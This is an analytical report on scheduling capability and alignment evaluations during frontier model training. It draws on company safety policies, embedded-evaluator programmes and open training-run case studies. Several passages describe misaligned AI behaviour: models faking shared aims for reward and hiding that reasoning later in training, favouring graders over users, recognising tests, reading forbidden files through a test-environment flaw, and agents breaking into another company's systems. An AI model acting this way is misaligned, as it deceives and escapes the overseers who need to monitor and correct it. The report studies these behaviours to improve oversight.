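Suppose a model's ability rises by g each time its effective compute doubles, and the developer tests it each time effective compute has grown r-fold. Between two tests, effective compute doubles log₂(r) times, so just before the next test the model may be g·log₂(r) more able than the last result showed. If weak elicitation hides a further e, a developer who wants to act before the model reaches a dangerous level T has to act at a score of

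T − g·log₂(r) − e.

The table applies this to an invented set of hacking tasks on which a success rate of 60 per cent would be dangerous. Ability rises by 6 points per doubling, and better elicitation would add 8 points. The last column assumes that the reference run's final test falls on day 90.

| Test at every | Rise between tests | Total margin (points) | Act at | Last gap in the reference run |
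|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold rise in compute | g | 14 | 46% | 45 days |
| Fourfold rise | 2g | 20 | 40% | 67.5 days |
| Sixfold rise | 2.6g | 23.5 | 36.5% | 75 days |

Testing more often soon stops helping. With weekly tests, effective compute grows by only 8 per cent in the last week of the run, and less than one point of ability can appear unseen. The 8 points for elicitation make up nearly all of the remaining margin, so the developer would gain more from better elicitation than from extra tests. Anthropic came to a similar view from experience, extending its testing cycle from three months to six in 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. An early version of the policy also mentioned using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation.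 On the reference run that would be $432,000, slightly more than the cost of all 104 standard passes.

Noise and delay widen the margin. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 40 per cent, the score has a standard error of 4.9 points. To be 95 per cent sure of not missing the threshold, a developer must widen the margin by another 8 points. If training continues for d days after a test on day t while experts study the result, ability rises by a further g·log₂(1 + d/t). Two weeks of study after a test on day 45 would add 2.3 points.

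Wide margins set off warnings for models that are still far from dangerous. At 6 points per doubling of effective compute, a 20-point margin is 3.3 doublings, so a model would trigger the warning with about a tenth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Halting there would be hard to justify. It makes more sense to respond with closer testing, as in any two-stage test, and stronger safeguards. OpenAI did roughly this with its model Astra, gathering more evidence after an early assessment that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concludes that Astra had reached that level, at which a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

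By the same formula, Anthropic's early rule left little margin. It required a sixfold buffer in compute between the tested model and the dangerous level. That buffer covers 2.6 doublings, and testing at every fourfold increase in compute uses up two of them. In the invented example, the remaining 0.6 of a doubling corresponds to 3.5 points, less than half of what elicitation alone requires.

The derivation depends on g being steady and known. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It judged the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might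 change suddenly with scale. If they do, no margin based on past growth is safe. A developer can at least use the largest rise per doubling in its records instead of the average.

### Tests near the frontier and tests of worse dangers

A developer must also decide which dangers to test for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places all dangers on one scale of severity, y. A sensitivity function, s(y), gives the rate at which the available tests reveal that a model has reached level y. The model's estimated danger, ŷ, is the highest level that any test reveals.

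If the model's true level is Y, the estimate is no higher than y only if every test between y and Y misses. In a small step of width du, the chance of a miss is 1 − s(u)du. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ s(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

Tests above Y do not affect the estimate, because the model fails them. If the sensitivity s equals k everywhere, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent sure of covering the shortfall needs a margin of about 3/k, so halving the sensitivity doubles the margin.

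In the paper's illustrations, severity runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and models become one level more dangerous at each time step. The table compares the results when developers test evenly across severity levels with the results when they have few tests for dangers above level 6.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected (time steps) |
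|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

The average lag can be misleading. It is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the tests are worse, because many crossings that better tests would have found late go undetected. A developer who reviews only the dangers it found would think its tests had improved.

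When Bova and colleagues concentrated test sensitivity on severe dangers, those above level 6, the average lag grew by about one time step, and the estimate fell far behind the true level before the threshold was reached. A developer then gets little warning and may cut its testing budget because danger does not seem to be rising. But testing only near the current frontier lets the error grow whenever models improve faster than expected. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier, which track the trend, and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how late the developer can notice a crossing. They also warn against starting late, since the developer then has to build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

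Competition could make this worse. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in new tests at first and then cut back. The early tests keep the estimate accurate until models become too capable for them to measure, and a large error appears just past the threshold. Several years of accurate estimates are therefore weak evidence that the tests will work on the next model.

These results show how the parts of a testing plan interact, but not how much to spend. The numbers are invented, the tests are assumed never to give false positives, and Bova and colleagues say it is hard to infer sensitivity from real evaluations. A developer could roughly estimate sensitivity by taking older models that later turned out to have a dangerous ability and counting how many of the original tests had revealed it. The model also puts every danger on a single scale, but a good hacking test may reveal little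 about dangerous abilities in biology, and each kind of danger needs its own tests near the frontier and beyond it.

### Behaviour that disappears before the end of training

A model usually keeps a dangerous ability once it has one, but misaligned behaviour may not persist. Suppose a model discovers during reinforcement learning that it earns more reward by pretending to share its developers' aims. At first it may write out this reasoning where a reviewer can read it, but after thousands of repetitions it may no longer need to, especially if training favours short answers. Penalising the misbehaviour that developers notice may also make the model more careful about when it misbehaves. Developers can make the problem worse if they respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on more pleasant examples.

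Nobody has yet observed this whole sequence in a real run, but there is evidence that relevant tendencies change during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on this. In that work, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly put the preferences of the grader that scores their attempts above users' instructions.

The chance of catching such an episode depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a developer runs a test every h days and the behaviour is visible for d days, where d is less than h. If the episode is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, a test falls within it with probability d/h, and a test with power β detects it with probability βd/h. Even a perfect test would therefore detect it with probability d/h.

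With a test every 4.2 days, a one-day episode has at most a 24 per cent chance of detection, or 12 per cent if the test's power is 0.5. If the developer tests only each time compute has risen fourfold, a three-day episode in the last gap between tests in the reference run has about a 4 per cent chance of detection. A test with low power can miss an ordinary fault and still find it on a later attempt, but a short episode may end before the next test, and the final evaluation may then find nothing.

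If something later looks suspicious, the developer can test stored checkpoints from earlier in the run, and the h in the bound becomes the interval between them. A run that saves every two hours produces about 12 checkpoints during a one-day episode. Keeping one checkpoint a day for the whole run would take about 117 terabytes at the checkpoint size Lablup reported, or roughly 6 per cent of the storage on its cluster. The developer can use these tests to learn how a behaviour arose, but they come too late to prevent harm during the episode.

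Reading transcripts from training covers the time between tests. Reviewing 15,000 a day at 8 cents each costs $108,000 over the reference run. If a behaviour appears in one transcript in 10,000 for a single day, that day's sample has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one example. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is difficult if the model no longer explains its actions. Unlike separate tests, training transcripts also show whether the behaviour earned reward, which matters because deception that training has rewarded thousands of times is much more worrying than deception in an artificial test.

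### Outside assessment of a training run

These arguments have led some evaluators to ask for access to the run itself. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals), makes the case for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a new model internally. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo Research argues that final tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier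 in development.

In the shallowest assessment of a training run, the developer runs an outside assessor's tests on intermediate checkpoints and returns the transcripts, or lets the assessor query the checkpoints. A deeper assessment covers the training data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's attempts at them. The assessor can also examine the record of the developer's decisions, including what the developer noticed at each point and how it changed the training in response. That record matters because a series of individually sensible fixes can together teach a model to hide a problem.

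The case for testing intermediate checkpoints for scheming depends on two uncertain guesses: that scheming would be visible at some point in training, and that it would be much harder to see by the end. If it were never visible, these tests would miss it too, and if it stayed visible, testing the final model would be enough. Better tools for reading a model's internal computations could also make these tests less important. But a developer can't rule out that scheming would be visible early and hidden later, and testing intermediate checkpoints takes little compute compared with training them.

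Developers could do all this themselves, and they know their own systems better than outsiders do. But they have a commercial incentive to find reward hacking that slows learning, and less incentive to look for a tendency that doesn't make the product worse. Outsiders also have little reason to trust a company's assurances about evidence it keeps secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason to let evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions.

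Confidentiality is the hardest practical objection to giving outside assessors access to a training run. Some secrets, such as training data or millions of transcripts, are valuable only in bulk, and a developer can protect these by having assessors work on its own machines and limiting what data leaves them. Other secrets, such as an improvement to the training algorithm, can be stated in a sentence and easily remembered, so contracts are the main protection. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with an old run, or by sharing only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

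Cost is a weaker objection. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI involves six people for four months. At an assumed $30,000 per person per month, that is $720,000, or 1.7 per cent of the cost of the reference run. Assessors can work while training continues, so they need not cause the delay to release that tests of a finished model often do. But four months is longer than the reference run, so unless the assessors report problems as they find them, their work will mainly improve the next run.

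OpenAI's first embedded assessments are now under way. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run yet, and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from it. METR had much less access for GPT-5, starting four weeks before release. It still considered whether incremental further development could be dangerous, and wrote that developers should ideally assess this before or during training. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking in a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded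 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Outside researchers still have limited access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can explain how these limits affect its conclusions, so readers will know roughly how much weight to give a report that finds no problems.

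Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, but there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Any evaluation is worth running only if its findings influence decisions, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions or if evaluators lack access or resources.

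### What the rules say about timing

The first company frameworks tied tests to increases in compute. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

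The companies needed the time limits because compute is a poor measure of progress after pre-training. If a model is retested only when its effective compute has grown fourfold, the next test isn't due until further training has used three times as much effective compute as all the training before it. A model may gain new skills from far less reinforcement learning than that. A time limit at least guarantees another test, though six months is twice the length of the reference run.

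Anthropic's policy no longer has a compute trigger. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current. It requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A 90-day run could therefore begin and end between two reports. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, through misalignment or by automating research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start with that determination, so the rule does not limit how long Anthropic can take to detect the risks.

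The consequences of a bad result have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level of ability. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer might leave less careful ones in front. It still commits Anthropic to delaying highly capable models in some cases, for example if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The response to a given test result therefore depends partly on what competitors are doing, which makes the response harder to predict.

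OpenAI increasingly ties its checks to stages of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees start using a model, and further safeguards at public release. Stage-based rules require tests when the consequences change, but they don't limit how much a model can improve within a stage. Developers can still pause partway through a stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI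 temporarily paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 because of safety and security concerns.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions also dropped the fixed multiple and speak of evaluating its most powerful models regularly.

European rules moved in the same direction. In July 2025, the European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A draft had suggested tests at every two- to fourfold rise in compute, which implies a margin of between g and 2g before any allowance for elicitation. Under Measure 1.2 of the final text, developers instead run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. A developer can therefore place tests where its own risk is highest, including during reinforcement learning, but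 two companies that follow the Code may leave very different gaps between tests. To judge whether a company's triggers are adequate, a regulator would need to know how much the model could improve between them and how far below the danger level the company intends to act.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines laws that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI progress. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes the speed limits mainly to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without restraint. The limits would also make monitoring easier, because if capabilities rise half as fast, half as much improvement happens between tests on the same schedule.

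## What developers do: evaluation schedules in reported training runs

Company policies and the European code now leave developers to choose most of their own test points. Developers who have described their choices in recent runs usually evaluate at a fixed interval, use up to about a thousand questions per benchmark, and have engineers look at the resulting curves. Open projects give enough detail to compare these choices with the calculations. Frontier companies reveal less, although Anthropic describes some of the checks it makes during training.

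### Schedules in open projects

Hugging Face's configuration file for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 schedules a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. It limits each evaluation task to 1,000 questions and assigns 8 GPUs to evaluation, compared with 256 for training. Hugging Face tested SmolLM3 every two hours, or every 38 billion tokens at that run's speed. The K2 Team usually kept a checkpoint for evaluation about every 170 billion tokens.

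Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University and later joined Open Athena, had a different problem with its 8-billion-parameter model. While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep jumping around and the model looks worse than it would if they settled. Marin therefore lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, and later for 2,000 in every 20,000, partly to see how good the model really was. These phases took up a tenth of all steps, but they still trained the model, so most of that compute wasn't wasted. If a step in these phases was only half as useful as an ordinary one, the clearer readings would have taken 5 per cent of the compute.

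After 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin left the learning rate high and instead tested a running average of the parameters, which takes almost no extra compute. On one collection of web text, the averaged model's loss stayed about 0.015 bits per byte below the unaveraged model's. Because the gap was stable, the team could follow progress on the averaged model alone. At first, a silent bug in the code weighted the average the wrong way round, so the early readings barely differed from those of the unaveraged model.

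| Run | What the team measured | Training between readings | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Benchmarks, up to 1,000 questions each | 2.1 billion tokens | Up to 4,300, if it tested every save |
| SmolLM3 | Benchmarks | 38 billion tokens | About 290 |
| Marin 8B, first 2.7 trillion tokens | Loss on varied texts, with the learning rate lowered | 42 billion tokens, later 84 billion | About 42 |
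| K2 Team's largest model | Checkpoints kept for evaluation | 170 billion tokens | About 90 |

Hugging Face explains its choice of benchmarks in most detail for the small experiments that preceded SmolLM3. It used nine benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code, and dropped another, SIQA, which it considered too noisy. To save time, it limited most of them to 1,000 questions, for a total of about 8,000. At 50 per cent accuracy, noise from the choice of questions would give the average of the nine scores a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, 2 per cent of the total, but would contribute two fifths of the variance. Adding programming problems would therefore have reduced the noise in the average much more than lifting the 1,000-question limit.

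The team also changed the question format as training progressed. Models do poorly on lettered multiple-choice questions early in training, so the small experiments compared the probabilities of the full answers. The main run added lettered questions, which are more informative later in training.

In post-training, Hugging Face sampled several answers to each question in its smallest tests: 64 for each of the 30 problems in AIME25, a mathematics competition, 16 for each of 100 programming problems, and 8 for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each test yielded about 1,600 to 1,900 answers. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, sampling 64 answers per problem reduces the noise from rerunning AIME25 from 7.5 points to 0.9. That is low enough to follow one model over time, although 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Microsoft AI (2026) also used AIME25, along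 with a hard set of recent programming problems, to track its model MAI-Thinking-1 through reinforcement learning.

### SmolLM3's restart

When Hugging Face launched the SmolLM3 training run, the first problems showed up in signals that took no extra compute. Within hours, training speed collapsed because the storage system couldn't hold the full dataset. The data-loading software caused further slowdowns. Its replacement made the loss noisier because it read passages from each document in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. The team fixed these problems and relaunched.

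The next fault was the silent seed bug described earlier. SmolLM3 was too large to train efficiently on single GPUs, so the team used tensor parallelism, which split each layer across two GPUs. The software gave both halves the same random seed. By about one trillion tokens, the model was scoring below SmolLM2 despite having nearly twice as many parameters and better data.

At the run's normal speed, a trillion tokens takes about 53 hours, so a test every two hours would have produced about 26 evaluations before the team acted. A perfect test on that schedule finds a fault after an hour on average, so the interval between tests explains very little of the delay. Testing every hour would have doubled the number of scores, but they would still have looked healthy unless someone compared them with the right baseline.

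The earlier experiments had not exposed the bug either. The 3-billion-parameter ones also used tensor parallelism, so every model they compared had the bug. The team saw it immediately when they compared 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without tensor parallelism. Two of Hugging Face's standard 1-billion-parameter experiments take under 600 GPU-hours. If a comparison of that size had been enough to reveal the bug, running it before launch would have avoided the restart.

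Hugging Face reports three days on 384 GPUs and four days on 192 for the reset and debugging, which add up to the 46,080 GPU-hours mentioned earlier. The discarded training used about 20,200 of those hours. The next table shows how that number would have changed with the time of detection.

| When the team finds the fault | Training discarded (GPU-hours) | Share of the main run |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 hours | 4,600 | 2% |
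| After 53 hours, as happened | 20,200 | 7% |
| Halfway through | 138,000 | 50% |
| At the end | 276,000 | 100% |

Finding the fault after 12 hours would have saved 41 hours, or about 15,600 GPU-hours, worth $31,000 at the reference run's prices. On the reference run itself, 41 hours would be worth $820,000. But most of the possible loss would have come in the following weeks, and the team avoided it because it had SmolLM2's old results available. Earlier detection would not have saved the 18,432 GPU-hours listed at 192 GPUs if those were spent finding and testing the repair.

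The CUSUM rule with a threshold of 5 takes about 26 tests to detect a shortfall of 0.6 standard deviations, so it would have caught the problem before the engineers did if SmolLM3 was more than about 0.6 standard deviations below its expected score from early on. It is unclear how soon the gap was large enough to see. The rule also needs an expected score, and the team knew only that a larger model with better data should beat SmolLM2, not by how much. An alarm set to SmolLM2's own scores would have gone off only once SmolLM3 had fallen behind SmolLM2, which it should easily have beaten.

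### A cooldown that Marin ran twice

An unexpectedly low evaluation score also exposed a fault in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. After 160,000 steps, the team began a cooldown, a final stage in which the learning rate falls and the data improves. It lasted 32,000 steps, or 1.07 trillion tokens. The resulting model was generally strong, but it scored 54.7 per cent on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The gap was roughly 12 standard errors, so noise could not explain it. The same model did much better with a different style of prompt.

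The cause was contamination from a collection of mathematics data that contained GSM8K's test questions. The team had already changed its code to remove that file, but the cluster still held an older copy of the dataset. Contamination normally raises a score because the model has seen the answers. Here the model did badly because it had learned the questions from copies without the calculator annotations that appear in the benchmark's standard prompts.

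An alarm triggered only by low scores would have caught this case by luck. If the leaked questions had been in the standard format, the score would probably have risen, and a team watching for drops might have welcomed the increase. A suspicious improvement is also worth investigating, which requires running CUSUM in both directions and roughly doubles the number of false alarms at the same threshold.

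The fault was visible only in the individual benchmark scores. Averaged over 19 benchmarks, the faulty model scored 63.0 per cent, and OLMo 2 32B, the comparable open model, scored 63.2 per cent.

A second problem appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there. The loss on held-out text, which served as the kind of control described earlier, did not shift. This suggested a change in the data rather than damage to the model, although nobody had changed the data mixture. The team concluded that its shuffling method was producing long stretches of similar text.

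Marin went back to step 160,000, changed the shuffling and the mathematics data, and repeated the cooldown. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1 per cent, and the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 29.3 to 42.7. The new run also included better mathematics and code data, so not all of the gain came from removing the faults. The discarded cooldown was equivalent to a sixth of the 6.4 trillion tokens used to train the final model. If the team had recognised the contamination a quarter of the way through the cooldown, it would have saved about 0.8 trillion tokens. The GSM8K score may not have looked odd by then, however, since a model may need to see leaked questions several times before they affect its score. The shuffling problem became visible, as a shift in the loss, only when 94 per cent of the cooldown was over, so a test for that shift could not have saved much.

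Some strange evaluation results are harmless. When Marin lengthened the low-learning-rate phases of its 8-billion-parameter run, the loss fell on most web text but rose on several collections of social-media posts. Those texts ended with a space, unlike the training data, so as the model got better at predicting text in the training data's format, it got worse at predicting the extra space.

### Judging a loss spike

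For about 70,000 steps, Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many more sudden jumps in its loss than the smaller run. The project works in public, and some outsiders predicted that the run would fail, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The team continued the run because the loss recovered quickly and the model was doing much better for the compute used than the team's earlier models.

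The team did add automatic protections. From about step 72,000, it limited the size of any update more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. It also adopted a rule, modelled on one in the OLMo project, that skips such updates. If update sizes followed a bell curve, this rule would skip about one healthy step in 44. That rate would be far too high if each false alarm stopped the run, but here each one loses only a single update. This fits the earlier result that the best alarm limit is lower when false alarms do less harm.

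The protections reduced the spikes but did not remove their cause. At step 80,000 the run became unstable, and rebuilding the optimizer's records or switching to a different optimizer helped only briefly. The team then added a component that keeps part of the model's attention mechanism within bounds and continued training from the existing weights. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

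An earlier change would have spared the team a difficult few weeks, but the 2.7 trillion tokens of training before the change were still useful, and recovery took less than half a per cent as many tokens. The reference run's assumption that a fault spoils all later training would have greatly exaggerated the loss. An engineer deciding whether to stop for a spike needs to estimate how much of the training will survive the repair, and the model's good scores gave this team some evidence of that.

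The frequency of such trouble varies widely. The K2 Team returned to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models trained on 10, 10 and 17 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. Marin saw very few spikes at 8 billion parameters, which was one reason it left out the stabilising component at 32 billion. A developer's record of trouble-free runs can therefore be a poor guide to its next, larger run.

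### Forecasting the result before the run

Marin has since dealt with part of the baseline problem by predicting its results. It trains a series of small models, fits a curve of loss against compute, and publishes a forecast for the large run. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of a model from one such series, reports that the forecast for the largest run was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. That run used 300 times as much compute as the experiments used to make the forecast. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that a later run with 129 billion parameters finished within 1 per cent of its forecast.

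Because loss changes slowly with compute, even these small errors correspond to much larger differences in compute. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a loss 1 per cent above the forecast would correspond to wasting about 18 per cent of the compute, and a loss 0.2 per cent above it to wasting about 4 per cent. With a forecast that may be off by 1 per cent, developers can detect a badly broken run but not a modest inefficiency. Such a forecast is still a better reference for an alarm rule than the scores of a smaller predecessor.

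Marin published the whole training run of its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, while it was under way. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a prediction of the final score on Paloma, a standard benchmark that Marin also used to follow its 8-billion-parameter run. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the small models behind the prediction used about 1 per cent of the final run's compute and also revealed abnormal gradients before launch. The team then added a penalty that keeps the model's raw outputs from growing too large.

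Marin had learned the value of that penalty in a side experiment with its 8-billion-parameter model. The training loss had slowly risen as the learning rate fell, and the team found the cause only after tracking the size of each part of the model. It then used the penalty in the main run's final cooldown and made it the default for later runs. A calculation confined to one run leaves out this benefit to other runs.

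Small trial models can expose a design flaw before it wastes compute on the main run, but developers still need to evaluate the main run to catch a corrupted file that appears on day 50 or a problem that arises only at full size.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives 5 November 2026 as the end of pre-training, after 18 trillion tokens. The published loss curve marks five changes during the run: one to how the work was divided among processors, two to the data, and two to the length of the texts. Each change was a natural time for an extra test, and five extra passes on the reference run would cost $20,000.

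### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

A system card describes a finished model, so it usually mentions tests during training only in passing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes capability tests on several snapshots, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring of behaviour during training. For Claude Mythos 5.1, that monitoring covered every training step. Capability tests are therefore run at intervals, while behaviour is monitored almost continuously.

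Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 took unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and that the model took these actions to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a separate goal. Even at that rate, ten million completions could include nearly a thousand cases. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests, openly malicious acts or long-running deception. How reassuring that is depends on how many completions were monitored and how reliably the monitor detects such behaviour. If a perfect monitor finds nothing in a million completions, the true rate is probably below three in a million, but if the monitor recognises only one case in ten, that limit rises to 30 in a million. During outside testing, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as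 low in severity.

Separate tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far. The same card covers the model's apparent emotional state during post-training, another measurement taken from training itself.

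Tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 found that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on its website, and planned to address it through training in future models. A test near the end of a run can therefore lead to a quick fix outside the model and a slower one in the next run, without stopping or repeating the training.

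Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It judged the new model no more capable overall and found no new worrying tendencies. The earlier calculations support lighter capability testing of a model that remains less capable than a well-tested predecessor, but the argument is weaker for behaviour, because a less capable model can still have learned a bad habit from a different set of training tasks.

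### Undisclosed and not done

A long model card may still omit the testing schedule. The Mythos 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. To compare a developer's practice with the calculations, an outsider would need the interval between snapshots, the number of test items, the alarm level, the measured power and the compute used, none of which can be learned from a final score.

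If a report doesn't mention a step, the developer may still have done it. Hugging Face's table of compute for SmolLM3 lists the main run, the experiments and the debugging but not evaluation, although every saved checkpoint triggered a test. The 1,000-question limit for SmolLM2 appears in a configuration file that few readers of a technical report would open. Companies with trade secrets to protect may well leave out much more.

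Developers sometimes admit that they failed to do something, and these admissions are much better evidence of a gap in monitoring than an omission from a system card. Hugging Face says that it began post-training before many of its tests were ready, and that its main long-document test became available only a few days before release. It also had not tested tensor parallelism separately before launching SmolLM3. Marin accidentally switched off one of its protections against loss spikes for several thousand steps, shortly before the run became unstable.

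### How practice compares with the calculations

Open projects mostly use fixed intervals, which seems reasonable because adjusting the schedule to a changing fault rate saved little in the calculations. However, an interval fixed in steps can still change in tokens. Marin kept permanent checkpoints of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, but the number of tokens per step quadrupled during training, so the gap between checkpoints grew from 84 billion tokens to 335 billion.

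These runs also allow a rough estimate of the fault rate. Four faults in three runs affected the main model and were silent at first. SmolLM3 had its seed bug, Marin's larger model had the contamination and the poor shuffling, and Marin's smaller model had outdated settings for representing token positions, which the team noticed only after 2.7 trillion tokens. If faults are independent, the true rate is probably between 0.4 and 3.4 per run, a range that includes the two assumed for the reference run. At rates in that range, the best interval for a perfect $4,000 test on the reference run would be between 16 hours and two days.

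The count has weaknesses. Teams may be more likely to write a long retrospective after an eventful run, the count omits faults that nobody found, and the runs differed in length. More importantly, all four faults were present from the start of a run or came in with new data, which doesn't fit a constant fault rate. This pattern favours checks before launch and extra tests after each change. Regular tests are still necessary, because the seed bug took two days to become apparent and the shuffling problem took much longer.

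The share of compute used for evaluation is harder to determine from the reports. If SmolLM2's eight evaluation GPUs handled one job at a time and were never idle, they used 3.1 per cent as much compute as training. SmolLM3's spare machine, which also did development work, had 2.1 per cent as many GPUs as the main run. Both figures are upper estimates for that hardware, and they are close to the computed optimum of 1 to 3 per cent for ordinary tests. Hugging Face used far more compute on experiments with small models and data mixtures, which took 115,200 GPU-hours, or 42 per cent as many as the main run.

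Practice differs most from the theory in the alarm rules. Open projects automate decisions about signals that arrive at every step, such as an unusually large update. Hugging Face also had automatic alerts for failing hardware and treated any lasting departure from the normal training speed as a warning. Its engineers monitored benchmark scores by watching the curves on a dashboard. People can notice an odd pattern that no rule covered, as Marin's team did with GSM8K, but they are less reliable than CUSUM at adding up small shortfalls over 26 evaluations.

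### The case for informal monitoring

Developers can fairly reply that frequent parallel evaluation costs too little to need optimising. NVIDIA's *Continuous Checkpoint Evaluation* describes a tool that looks for new checkpoints and submits a separate evaluation job for each. In its example, the tool looks every 300 seconds and each job gets eight GPUs for at most four hours. At the reference run's prices, a job costs at most $64. The best interval for a perfect test at that price is 2.6 hours, which is close to Hugging Face's two-hour schedule. Running evaluations on a machine that would otherwise sit idle adds no compute cost.

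This argument works for small benchmark suites but not for a $100,000 set of dangerous-capability tests. Running those tests every two hours would cost more than twice as much as training the reference model. The argument also leaves out the time people spend interpreting results and dismissing false alarms.

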